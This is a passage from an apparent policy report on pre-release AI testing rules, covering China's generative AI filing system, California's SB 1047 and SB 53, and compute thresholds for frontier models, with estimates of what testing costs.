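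Foreign companies must file if they serve the Chinese public, but Chinese companies that serve only foreign customers don't have to. The Interim Measures have no special rule for open-weight models. Publishing weights doesn't obviously count as providing a service, since the standard defines a provider as anyone offering an interactive or programming interface, "etc." A developer can probably publish its weights first and file its own chatbot later. It still has reason to file if it wants Chinese customers, because TC260 required public services built on someone else's foundation model to use one that had been through the filing process.

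Because of these exemptions, China's pre-launch delay hurts its developers less than a US delay of the same length would. China's rule did not cover the US companies that used Chinese models through OpenRouter in 2026, so their suppliers could serve them without waiting for a filing number. A US rule that delayed all public releases would also delay foreign sales.

### How long companies waited

Beijing officials said in February 2026 that they had cut the average wait from four months to two by giving applicants one-on-one guidance, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). The shorter wait is still twice as long as the period in Trump's order. It is unclear whether the average includes time spent preparing an application or fixing a rejected one. Beijing had 216 filed models by then, roughly a quarter of the national total, and the wait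 may have been longer in provinces with less experience.

The number of approvals has risen every year. The Carnegie Endowment counts 64 services in 2023 and 238 in 2024, and MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports another 446 in 2025. The Cyberspace Administration of China's latest notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), gives a total of 1,245 by October 31, which implies 497 approvals in the first ten months of 2026.

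| Period | Services filed | Filed per month | Apps registered |
|---|---|---|---|
| August–December 2023 | 64 | 14 | not reported |
| 2024 | 238 | 20 | 105 (all before 2025) |
| 2025 | 446 | 37 | 330 |
| January–October 2026 | 497 | 50 | 520 |

These figures leave out the firms that turned to industrial AI, and Sheehan doesn't name or count them. A burdensome rule would push firms toward industrial tools, which are exempt unless the public uses them. But competition with Alibaba and Baidu would have put many small firms off chatbots anyway.

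MLex's *China's generative AI startups rise 28% in first half of 2026* reports 55,000 new generative AI companies in those six months. With so few filings, nearly all of them must be building on someone else's model, selling to businesses, still preparing a product or ignoring the rule. This growth is evidence against the claim that testing mandates keep startups out, at least for startups that use models instead of training them. It is weak evidence about new frontier developers, which are rare in any country. Registration may favor established developers, because a startup that wants the easier procedure has to build on a model that has already been filed.

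Some companies ignore the rules. In July 2026, regulators reported that the first phase of an enforcement campaign had dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), the monthly bulletin of the law firm Merits and Tree. That is over six times the number of services and apps that had completed filing or registration by October. The campaign covered several kinds of violation, so it is unclear how many of the products had skipped filing or registration. If many had, the rule has burdened the industry less than its text suggests.

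The treatment of updates may matter even more. The standard requires developers to repeat their own safety assessment after an important update. In September and October 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China announced 133 new filings and only one change to an existing filing, although Chinese companies update their models constantly. Some of the 133 may be new versions under new names, but companies seem to wait mostly once per service. If so, the delay falls mainly on newcomers. Trump's order would instead apply to each sufficiently capable new model, so an established developer would go through the process repeatedly.

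### Does China refute the China argument?

Sheehan bases his case against the China argument on how heavy Beijing's rules are. He counts more than half a dozen binding AI regulations and judges the testing rules far more burdensome than either version of Trump's order. When the Interim Measures took effect, the best Chinese models were far behind and the gap looked likely to widen. By early 2025, DeepSeek's success had alarmed Silicon Valley and wiped hundreds of billions of dollars off US technology stocks. Sheehan doesn't think regulation caused this success, only that a country can regulate AI and still compete.

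That refutes the strongest version of the China argument, which is that any country that makes developers test and wait falls behind. A more careful opponent would say that China would have caught up sooner without the rules. Sheehan's comparison can't settle this because we can't observe how China would have done without them.

As a rough upper limit, if every Chinese model had waited four months before anyone could use it, removing the wait would have cut the average lag from seven months to three. The real effect must be much smaller, because developers could publish weights, sell abroad and train the next model while officials considered the application. But even a tenth of the maximum would add 12 days to the lag, which would be too small to notice in the overall trend.

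Chinese developers also had some protection from competition while they waited for permission. The government shields its home market from the major Western competitors, so a Baidu user in Shanghai couldn't easily switch to ChatGPT, and domestic rivals faced the same procedure. This helps explain how chatbots could spread quickly under a strict rule. ByteDance's chatbot Doubao had over 382 million monthly users in the first half of 2026, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's AI Sector Attracts Over 95 Billion Yuan in Financing* (2026). American developers have less protection because their customers can switch to Chinese models, although the June recall seems to have led few to do so.

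China is also an imperfect example of heavy regulation because its leaders were easing off while its companies caught up. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the shock of ChatGPT and a weak economy persuaded them to give up some control in exchange for growth between late 2022 and early 2025. They softened the Interim Measures and put off a comprehensive AI law. The legal scholar Zhang Linghan titled an analysis of the change "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security". China still regulated AI more heavily than the United States did, but its government apparently believed that strict rules could hold companies back.

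### Chips, money and researchers

Sheehan thinks that policy matters much less than capital, research talent and computing power. Talent is probably China's greatest strength, since it produces more top AI researchers than any other country. (The state restricts some of them, too. Employees at DeepSeek have reportedly had to surrender their passports.)

A shortage of computing power has held China back, but less at first than people expected. The United States restricted exports of advanced chips in October 2022. The Carnegie Endowment judges that the early effect was modest because Chinese companies had stockpiled chips and Nvidia designed new ones that complied with the controls. Chinese developers therefore had enough hardware to make progress during the first years of the Interim Measures. By 2025 the shortage was more serious and may have delayed DeepSeek's R2 model. Someone who looked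 only at release dates could easily mistake that sort of delay for an effect of regulation.

Regulation may have made investors more reluctant to fund Chinese AI developers. Venture funding for Chinese AI startups fell by nearly 50% in the year to the first quarter of 2025, and the Carnegie Endowment lists regulatory scrutiny among the reasons, along with slow growth and geopolitical uncertainty. The decline didn't stop DeepSeek, which was backed by a hedge fund, and funding has since become easier to raise. The Beijing Municipal Government reports that the city's AI industry raised more than 95 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, or nearly $14 billion at seven yuan to the dollar. In July, Z.ai raised about HK$31 billion by selling new shares, according to Merits and Tree.

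The timing also suggests that regulation was a minor influence. China narrowed the gap in the two years after it introduced its most demanding AI rule. Sheehan writes that American companies have more recently regained some of their advantage because they have more capital and computing power, and this happened while approvals in China were getting faster. If testing rules were the main influence, the gap should have widened at first and then narrowed. The rules could still have had a smaller effect.

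### Regulators with practice

Beijing's shorter waits fit Sheehan's view that the regulators improved with experience. When they first met companies to discuss algorithms in 2022, they had a crude understanding of the technology. Years of writing test procedures and reviewing the results taught them what to ask for. They also issued narrow rules quickly, left many details to technical standards they could revise, and reused tools from earlier rules. The filing system for chatbots, for instance, grew out of the one for recommendation algorithms.

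Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei, DeepSeek and MiniMax helped draft the 2025 standard. Their involvement presumably made the tests easier to run and may have made them easier to pass. But the pass marks for training data, answers and refusals are the same as in the 2024 document, so officials didn't shorten the wait by lowering them.

The tests may have become less strict in other ways. The Carnegie Endowment suggests that officials came to see chatbots as less of a threat to censorship, because a bad answer reaches one user while a viral post can reach millions. An agency testing whether chatbots help people make biological weapons couldn't use that reasoning to relax its tests, since a dangerous answer to one user might be enough to enable an attack.

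If practice explains most of the improvement, a new American testing mandate would probably cause its longest delays in the first year or two. CAISI has more experience than Chinese regulators had in 2022, but most of it comes from voluntary testing, where it did not have to decide whether a company could release its model. The first developers tested under the mandate would bear most of the burden while CAISI learned, and they would be the same few companies that the American lead depends on.

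## California's SB 1047 and the fear for startups and open-source developers

In August 2024 California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to test them for dangerous capabilities before release. The mandate was far milder than China's, but the fight over it was much louder. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, so nobody can measure what it would have cost. But its opponents made specific predictions about startups, open-source developers and companies leaving the state, and the lighter law that California adopted a year later allows a partial check of those predictions.

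### What the bill would have required

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The final text of the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (California Legislature, 2024) covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a computing cost above $100 million. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft and misuse, build the ability to shut it down, and write a safety protocol explaining how it would be tested and when it would be shut down. The developer would also have had to publish a copy of the protocol, without trade secrets and other sensitive details, and send it to the state attorney general.

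Before releasing a model, the developer had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a "critical harm". Critical harms included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. They also included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from serious crimes that a model committed with little human oversight. The developer had to record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and it could not release a model that still posed an unreasonable risk. The same duties applied before the company used the model internally for anything beyond training and evaluation. Testing could therefore have delayed the company's own researchers, unlike the 30-day period in Trump's order.

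Under SB 1047, developers would have decided for themselves whether to release a model, without government testing or approval. Their signed statement of compliance would not have been due until 30 days after release. Wiener (2024), in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, pointed out that OpenAI's Sam Altman had recommended a stricter requirement to Congress, a license or government clearance.

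Outside auditors would have checked each developer's compliance every year from 2026, but developers could have released models without waiting for an audit. The bill would have delayed releases only through the developer's own tests, which the largest companies had already promised the White House they would run. For those companies, the new burdens would have been mostly documentation, audits and legal risk. The attorney general could have asked a court to stop any violation, and could have sought fines if a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Fines would have been capped at 10% of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and 30% for later ones, or about $10 million and $30 million for a model just over the $100 million threshold.

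### Which startups would it have covered?

Wiener's main answer to worries about startups was that the bill did not cover them. In a July 2024 reply to two of the bill's loudest opponents, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, he wrote that no publicly released model had yet used 10^26 FLOP (Wiener, 2024). Even the Llama models Meta released that month fell outside the bill, according to Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models*.

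Most startups don't train large models. They take an existing model, often with open weights, and fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own data. Under the bill's final text, someone who fine-tuned a covered model would have taken on a developer's duties only if the fine-tuning used at least 3×10^25 FLOP and cost more than $10 million. If 10^26 FLOP cost $100 million, 3×10^25 FLOP would cost $30 million, so a startup that spent $1 million adapting a model would have been far below both thresholds.

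The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024), which had invested in nearly 100 AI companies, did not believe the exemption would last. It argued that AI startups routinely raised more than $100 million to train models, and that the computing power used in training was growing about fourfold a year. It also listed three models that had already passed 3×10^25 FLOP.

This argument misuses the 3×10^25 limit, which applied only to fine-tuning a model that the bill already covered. None of the three models on the list (GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Ultra and the largest Llama 3.1) was a fine-tuned version of a covered model. Money raised from investors also isn't the same as the computing cost of one model. A state agency could have changed the compute thresholds from 2027, but the $100 million minimum would have stayed in the law. As computing gets cheaper, a developer can do more of it before reaching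 that minimum.

The argument is stronger for a startup that wants to compete at the frontier. A new company training its first $150 million model would have had to meet the same protocol and audit requirements as Google. If those cost a hypothetical $5 million, they would have added about 3% to its computing bill, a real but small disadvantage.

### The fear of liability

Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California’s AI safety bill* (2024) reported that Y Combinator, a startup incubator, had organized an open letter against the bill, signed by more than 130 startup founders. The founders warned that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate how others would misuse their software, because an early version of the bill required companies to certify their safety assessments under penalty of perjury.

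Wiener replied that perjury means knowingly lying under oath, so an honest mistake would not count. Andreessen Horowitz thought this understated the problem, because executives would have had to swear to predictions about risks that nobody could measure well, and cautious lawyers would have told them to list every imaginable danger. Startups, unlike large companies with lawyers on staff, would have had to hire them. The legislature later removed the reference to perjury, which addressed the most serious part of this objection, but executives would still have had to sign statements about uncertain risks.

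Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher and entrepreneur, wanted lawmakers to regulate particular applications of AI, not the models themselves. In *Blenders Versus Bombs*, Ng (2024) compared a model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender or a guided bomb. He argued that if motor makers were liable for every harmful use, they would shut down or make motors too weak to be useful.

The final bill was narrower than the law in Ng's analogy. A developer would have faced fines only for breaking one of its duties, such as the duty to take reasonable care, so misuse of its model would not have been enough. The bill also excluded harms to which the model did not materially contribute and harms from information the public could easily find elsewhere. It was aimed at models that could give attackers knowledge they lacked, whereas a motor adds little to a bomb-maker's knowledge.

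Meta complained that the bill would require developers to meet standards that didn't exist, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Wiener cited draft federal guidance and the commitments companies had made at a summit in Seoul, and argued that a legislature that waited for complete standards would never act. But Meta's complaint had some merit, since two years later Khan still found no agreed way to measure some of the risks in OpenAI's proposal.

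### Universities and the shutdown rule

Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, made the best-known case that the bill would harm academia. Li (2024), in *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm*, conceded that academic models were below the bill's threshold but argued that they would cross it if the government gave universities the computing power they needed. Her more immediate worry was that students and researchers, who study open-weight models that companies publish, would hesitate to build on a model if its developer had to be able to switch it off.

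Wiener answered that developers had to be able to shut down only the models in their own possession. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus gave Li much the same reply in *Dear Fei-Fei*. But the wording seems to have been less clear when Li wrote. Andreessen Horowitz found that the early August version applied this limit to modified copies but not to original models. The final text applied it to both, so nobody would have needed a way to shut down copies on a student's computer.

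The bill did not exempt nonprofits. Yacine Jernite, a researcher at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, told Fortune (2024) that public or philanthropic organizations might train covered models too. They would have had less revenue to pay for audits than a company selling its model. In 2024 this was still a future problem, because even Meta's largest open model fell below the threshold.

### How the bill changed

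The amendments of August 2024 addressed many of these complaints. Anthropic had asked the legislature to drop a proposed state agency called the Frontier Model Division, limit penalties to cases of harm or imminent risk, and remove the language about perjury, according to *AI Safety Newsletter #40* from the Center for AI Safety, whose affiliate co-sponsored the bill. The legislature made those changes. The final text also required developers to take "reasonable care", a familiar standard in American law, instead of providing "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe. It exempted safety protocols and audit reports from public records requests, which had been another of Andreessen Horowitz's concerns.

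The final bill made one duty stricter by starting outside audits in 2026 instead of 2028, the date the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had earlier proposed.

After the amendments, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though it wasn't certain. It called the burden feasible for companies like itself and expected the bill not to cover most smaller developers. The biggest benefit it saw was making companies more honest about safety. Several already had safety protocols, but nothing stopped them from misleading the public about whether they followed those protocols or what their tests had found.

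Anthropic still worried that the state could issue binding rules for auditors, that developers had too little time to report incidents, and that the attorney general could act before any harm occurred. That power contradicts what Wiener wrote in July, that the state could sue only after a catastrophe.

Anthropic would have had to obey the bill, so it had good reason not to understate the bill's costs. But it already had a safety protocol, so it stood to gain if competitors had to write one, and its view is weak evidence of what a smaller company could afford. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) were more critical, welcoming the added flexibility and clarity but saying the bill's basic design still had substantial problems.

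### Would companies have left?

OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill on the same day that Anthropic wrote to Newsom. OpenAI argued that the federal government should handle national security risks, and predicted that SB 1047 would lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California. Y Combinator thought companies outside the state would escape the burden, which would give companies in California a strong reason to move.

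Wiener answered that the bill applied to any developer doing business in California, wherever it had its headquarters. He said a company could avoid the bill only by giving up customers in what he called the world's fifth-largest economy. Andreessen Horowitz replied that the bill contained no condition about doing business in California, and that courts generally presume a state's law doesn't apply outside its borders. On the firm's reading, a company could have avoided the bill by moving its laboratory to Texas. The final definition of a developer doesn't mention California, so a court might have had to decide whether the bill covered developers based elsewhere.

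The two sides also cited different precedents on whether companies would leave California. Andreessen Horowitz noted that Tesla and Hewlett Packard Enterprise had moved their headquarters to Texas and that San Francisco and San Jose had lost technology jobs between 2022 and 2023. But the news report it cited on Hewlett Packard Enterprise attributed that move to saving money and recruiting staff, not to a safety rule. Wiener recalled that companies had also threatened to leave over California's 2018 privacy law, and that the state remained the center of the industry. Wiener's example is better evidence because it concerns a comparable regulation, though privacy rules don't restrict which products a company may release.

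In a letter published by House Science Committee Democrats, Lofgren raised the more plausible possibility that companies would stay in California but refuse to release models there, as Meta had recently done with some models in Europe.

### Newsom's veto

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, but he did not predict that they would leave. He objected mainly that the bill covered models based on their size and cost. He wrote that smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that it applied the same strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not a company used the model in a risky setting.

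Newsom's criticism that the bill covered only the largest models was nearly the opposite of the startups' fear that it would cover too many developers. Addressing his criticism would have meant covering more small companies. He agreed with Wiener that California shouldn't wait for a catastrophe and that developers must adopt safety protocols. The veto therefore wasn't a finding that testing would cost too much, although Newsom worried about holding back innovation.

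### Why open weights are the hardest case

Many of the bill's critics worried most about its effect on open release. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024) supported its goals but asked Wiener for changes to protect open-source developers. In *Please Veto Senate Bill 1047*, 228 signatories, including the Berkeley professor Ion Stoica, warned that the bill would stifle open-source AI and discourage investment.

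Money is part of the problem. A company that sells access to its model can recover the cost of testing from customers. A company that publishes the weights may earn nothing from them directly, because anyone can run a copy. If publishing also brings a risk of large fines, the easiest response is to stop publishing. Meta made roughly this argument, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). The threat could reduce open releases even if the tests themselves were cheap. (A hold, on the other hand, costs such a developer little in lost sales. The startups waiting to build on the model bear most of the cost of delay.)

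Mistakes are also permanent, because a developer can't recall published weights the way Anthropic withdrew Fable 5. That is a reason to allow more time for the test before release.

The most difficult part of SB 1047 was its treatment of later modification. The bill would have required developers to explain how their tests dealt with changes others might make, including fine-tuning and the removal of safeguards. A company that kept its model on its own servers could have counted its filters and monitoring as protection. An open-weight developer would have had to assume that somebody would remove them, and Ng noted that there was no known defense against fine-tuning that strips out a model's safety training. A model that passed the test as a closed product might therefore have failed it if the weights were released.

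The AI Alliance, a coalition that includes Meta and IBM, thought this unfair because companies have little or no control over a model once someone downloads it, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*. But that lack of control also raises the risk. The bill would have made little difference to an open model that gave an attacker no real help. It could have blocked the release of open models capable enough to help with serious attacks, but exempting open models would have left out the ones that are hardest to control.

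A ban on releasing such models would also have been hard to enforce against foreign developers. California's attorney general could have fined Meta much more easily than a Chinese laboratory whose weights were already on thousands of computers. American startups could have kept building on Chinese models, so they would have lost less than their supporters feared. American open-weight developers, however, would have lost users to China.

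The American proposals of 2026 were designed mainly around control of access, and they would work unevenly for open weights:

- Trump's order puts its 30 days before release. An open-weight developer could let officials and trusted partners use the model on its own servers during that time, then publish the weights.
- Under OpenAI's proposal, a developer could release a model if CAISI missed its deadline. A late warning would still help with a hosted model, but it would come too late for one that people had already downloaded.
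- Anthropic's framework would let an agency restrict models already in use. For open weights, only the power to block a release beforehand would do much good.

### What happened after the veto

Stoica told The Markup that if SB 1047 passed, foreign open-source models, probably Chinese ones, would overtake American models within a year. Three of the six best open models already came from China, according to a ranking he had helped design.

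DeepSeek alarmed Silicon Valley within months of Newsom's veto of SB 1047, and by 2026 Chinese companies made the leading open-weight models. Many people would have blamed the bill for this if Newsom had signed it. SB 1047 might still have weakened the American position further, but the United States was losing its lead for other reasons.

Newsom set up a group of experts after the veto, and their report shaped the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), known as SB 53. Wiener wrote that bill too, and Newsom signed it in September 2025. It took effect on January 1, 2026, and requires much less than SB 1047 would have. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) compares SB 53 with New York's RAISE Act, a similar bill that was then awaiting the governor's decision and has since become law.

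| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 FLOP and $100 million | Over 10^26 FLOP |
| Extra condition for the main duties | None | Annual revenue over $500 million |
| Before release | Test the model and apply safeguards | Publish a report, with a summary of any risk assessments |
| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Yes | No |
| Ability to shut the model down | Required | Not required |
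| Yearly outside audit | Required from 2026 | Not required |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger |

Newsom had objected to judging models by their size, yet he signed a law with the same 10^26 threshold. The law's lighter duties probably mattered more to him than the threshold.

SB 53 protects startups more clearly. A company below the revenue threshold that trained a frontier model would have to publish little more than the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions, and the company's contact details. Most of this is already on an ordinary product page. The law counts publishing weights as deployment, so open-weight developers must publish the same report, but it doesn't make them responsible for controlling every copy.

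There is no evidence so far that SB 53 or the RAISE Act has driven a developer out of its state or reduced startup funding, and no company is known to have withheld a model from Californians because of SB 53. Anthropic and OpenAI both released their best public models in California in the summer of 2026, and the federal government caused the interruptions. Before Newsom signed SB 53, OpenAI boasted in its *Letter to Governor Newsom on harmonized regulation* that AI added billions of dollars to the state's budget.

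Experience under SB 53 is a weak test of the predictions about SB 1047, because SB 53 has been in force for less than a year and has no audit requirement, shutdown rule or ban on risky releases. Investment in AI has also grown so quickly that a small loss of startup funding would be hard to see. The evidence counts against the broad claim that any state law on frontier models would drive the industry away, but a law that stopped developers from publishing dangerous open-weight models could still have a much larger effect.

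OpenAI has since become more comfortable with some state rules. It supports SB 1119, a California bill on young people's safety that would require companies to address risks before offering young people a product and to undergo independent audits. This is at most a partial reversal, because OpenAI's 2024 letter had left room for state laws on narrower subjects. But it suggests that the company objected to SB 1047 mainly because it didn't want states regulating national security risks, rather than because it opposed pre-release checks or outside audits as such.

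## Compute thresholds: who would have to be tested

Despite Newsom's objection to judging models by their size, lawmakers keep returning to training compute because a developer can calculate it before training starts. Belfield (2024) points out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that people often learn what a model can do only after its developer has trained or even released it. Compute is therefore a rough stand-in for danger. The choice of threshold also largely settles the argument about startups, because a company below it has no testing duties.

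### Working out a model's training compute

A language model consists of adjustable numbers called parameters, and it learns from text split into tokens. In a dense model, every parameter helps to process every token, and a simple formula gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 comes from counting operations. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters then takes about four more.

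Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. That gives 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. This is nearly four times the EU's threshold of 10^25 but 38% of the American threshold of 10^26. To reach 10^26, Meta would have had to train the model on about 41 trillion tokens.

Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion per token, so the smaller number goes into the formula. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, that comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU threshold. DeepSeek built R1, its breakthrough model of early 2025, on top of V3.

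Outsiders can check such figures against reported hardware use. Meta reported using 30.8 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. If the chips ran at 40% of their top speed, a typical rate, they performed about 4.4 × 10^25 operations, within a fifth of the formula's answer. Closed developers usually publish neither parameter counts nor chip hours, so outside estimates for their models can easily be wrong by a factor of two. This is less of a problem for regulators, since the developer knows its own figure.

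### Where governments have drawn the line

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set its threshold at 10^26 FLOP, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. It made developers report the results of their safety tests but didn't require particular tests, and Trump revoked it in January 2025. California, New York and Illinois had all enacted frontier AI laws by October 2026, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), and Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* shows that all three use the same 10^26 threshold. Two federal proposals from the summer of 2026, the Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act, use it too.

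| Rule | Compute threshold | Added money test |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 (revoked) | 10^26 FLOP | None |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | None |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | 10^26 FLOP | Over $500 million in annual revenue, for the main duties |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 draft | 10^26 FLOP | Over $50 million in revenue, for any developer duties |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | 10^26 FLOP | Revenue and spending tests, for the heavier duties |

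The tenfold gap between the EU and US thresholds can decide whether an older model is covered. GPT-4, which Belfield puts at 2 × 10^25 FLOP, is above the EU threshold and far below the US one. The EU threshold is also more flexible. A model above it is presumed to pose "systemic risk", but the developer can try to rebut that presumption, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing such a risk.

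### How many models and developers

Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above 10^25 FLOP by June 2025, from about a dozen developers. Few models had passed 10^26 by then. Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast 103 to 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10^26. Epoch AI projected about ten models above 10^26 by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030.

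These forecasts are for models, and the number of companies will be much smaller. The 2025 count averages about two and a half models per developer. At that ratio, the 2028 forecast would mean roughly 18 to 60 developers with models above 10^26. That range is probably too high, because the largest companies release new models most often.

Belfield expected regulators to deal with only five to ten of the biggest companies, since no startup, academic group or open-source group could afford a frontier training run. But he assumed that the threshold would rise with the frontier. A threshold fixed at 10^26 would have covered hardly any models in 2024, and on these forecasts models above it will be common by the end of the decade.

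Financial thresholds reduce the number of companies covered much further. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) names four companies that the Great American AI Act would have subjected to audits twice a year: OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind.

### What a test costs next to a training run

Belfield argues that compliance would cost a small fraction of the cost of developing a frontier model, but he gives no figures. Developers don't publish the full cost of testing one model either, so an estimate has to combine published numbers with assumptions.

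The best published input for estimating the cost of testing is the computing time OpenAI used to search GPT-5.6 for jailbreaks, worth about $1.4 million at an assumed $2 an hour. If 25 employees also worked on the tests for three months, at $400,000 a year each including overheads, that would add $2.5 million. If outside testers charged another $1 million, the total would be about $5 million. Everything in this estimate except the computing hours is an assumption.

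The UK AI Security Institute's budget provides a rough check on the $5 million figure. The institute has about £66 million a year and tested more than 30 AI systems in its first two years, or around 15 a year. That is £4.4 million per system, or nearly $6 million. This overstates the cost of testing, because the budget also pays for a lot of general research, but it suggests that $5 million is the right order of magnitude.

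Training with 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million H100 hours at 40% of top speed, which costs $140 million at $2 an hour. A large laboratory would spend far more than that. Epoch AI projected in 2024 that the biggest training runs would cost over $1 billion by 2027, so the table uses $1 billion.

| Training run | Training compute | Computing cost | A $5 million test as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large laboratory | 7 × 10^26 | $1 billion | 0.5% |
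| Startup just over the American line | 10^26 | $140 million | 3.6% |
| Startup just over the EU line | 10^25 | $14 million | 36% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | $5.6 million | 89% |

(The DeepSeek figure is the company's own, and it also assumes $2 per chip hour.)

The table supports setting a threshold, because the same test would add little to a large laboratory's costs but could nearly double the cost of a small model. Doubling the cost of the test to $10 million would double every share in the table, but a startup training a model at 10^26 would still pay only about 7% of the model's cost. The European threshold looks much harder on small companies, at least if European regulators expect the same tests from everyone.

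The percentages for startups are probably too high. A weaker model may need fewer tests, because a quick check could show that it is far from able to help with a bioweapon. The final training run is also only part of a developer's spending. Epoch AI estimated that most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other work rather than the final runs of the models it released. If the final run were a fifth of a startup's development costs, the 36% would fall to about 7%.

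None of this includes the cost of delay, which a threshold also removes for companies below it, since they can release a model the day it's finished.

### Capable models that slip under

A compute threshold high enough to protect small firms may also exempt some dangerous models from testing. One reason is that training keeps getting more efficient. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language modeling halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today will take 10^25 in a little over two years.

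The usual reply is that new dangers show up in the largest models first, so testing those models would give society a couple of years' warning, and time to fix software or screen orders for synthetic DNA, before smaller ones catch up. This seems right, but a warning doesn't stop anyone from releasing the smaller models, and some dangers may have no good fix.

A regulator could instead lower the threshold, if the law allowed it. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a Commerce Department official would review the threshold at least every two years but could only raise it. Another bill, from 2025, would have let the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition, but Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that the definition would have taken effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution. Both provisions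 protect companies from a regulator that keeps expanding its reach, but they would leave the regulator little power over an efficient model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations.

Distillation creates a different gap, because a distilled model can pick up much of its teacher's ability without the teacher's training computing counting toward its total. The FRONTIER Act counts the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other substantial modification, but it doesn't mention computing that someone else used to train a teacher model. The EU AI Act's preamble counts the computing used to generate synthetic training data, which helps close the gap when a company distills its own model. The version of New York's bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 addressed the gap more directly by also covering models distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost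 more than $5 million.

A distilled model is usually weaker than its teacher, so tests of the teacher give some idea of the worst to expect. The harder case is a company that distills a competitor's model and strips out the safeguards, using far less compute than the threshold. American and Chinese companies could both do this, and a compute threshold alone would not cover them.

The compute used for reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems and learns from a score, is harder to measure. The California law and the FRONTIER Act both count it, but the simple formula doesn't work well here because the model may write hundreds of attempts at each problem, which also takes computing power. Developers have also moved effort from the initial training to this later stage. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used less total compute to train GPT-5 than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, so a threshold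 set between the two would have exempted GPT-5, although it was clearly the more capable model.

A training threshold doesn't count the computing power used when people run the model. A user can let the model reason for longer, or run a thousand copies on the same task, and get results that a quick question would never produce. Testers can account for this by giving a covered model a large amount of computing power during the test, but a model below the threshold would not have to be tested.

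### Cheaper computing pulls the other way

If computing gets cheaper, a fixed compute threshold will gradually cover smaller firms. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power a dollar buys has grown by about 30% a year. If that continues, a training run of 10^26 FLOP will cost about $38 million in five years, down from $140 million, and one of 10^25 FLOP will cost less than $4 million.

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, raised this objection in October 2026 against a draft bill written by Anthropic, which set the threshold at 10^25. He wrote that the draft would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). He has a point about any threshold that stays at 10^25. "Most of Silicon Valley" is an exaggeration, since most startups adapt other companies' models, but a young company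 that has raised venture capital can easily afford a few million dollars.

Two obvious fixes are raising the compute threshold over time or adding a spending test, as SB 1047 did with its $100 million minimum. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Newsom commissioned after vetoing the bill, describes thresholds as often imperfect but necessary. It recommends planning for changes from the start, so that lawmakers can replace the measure itself as well as update the number.

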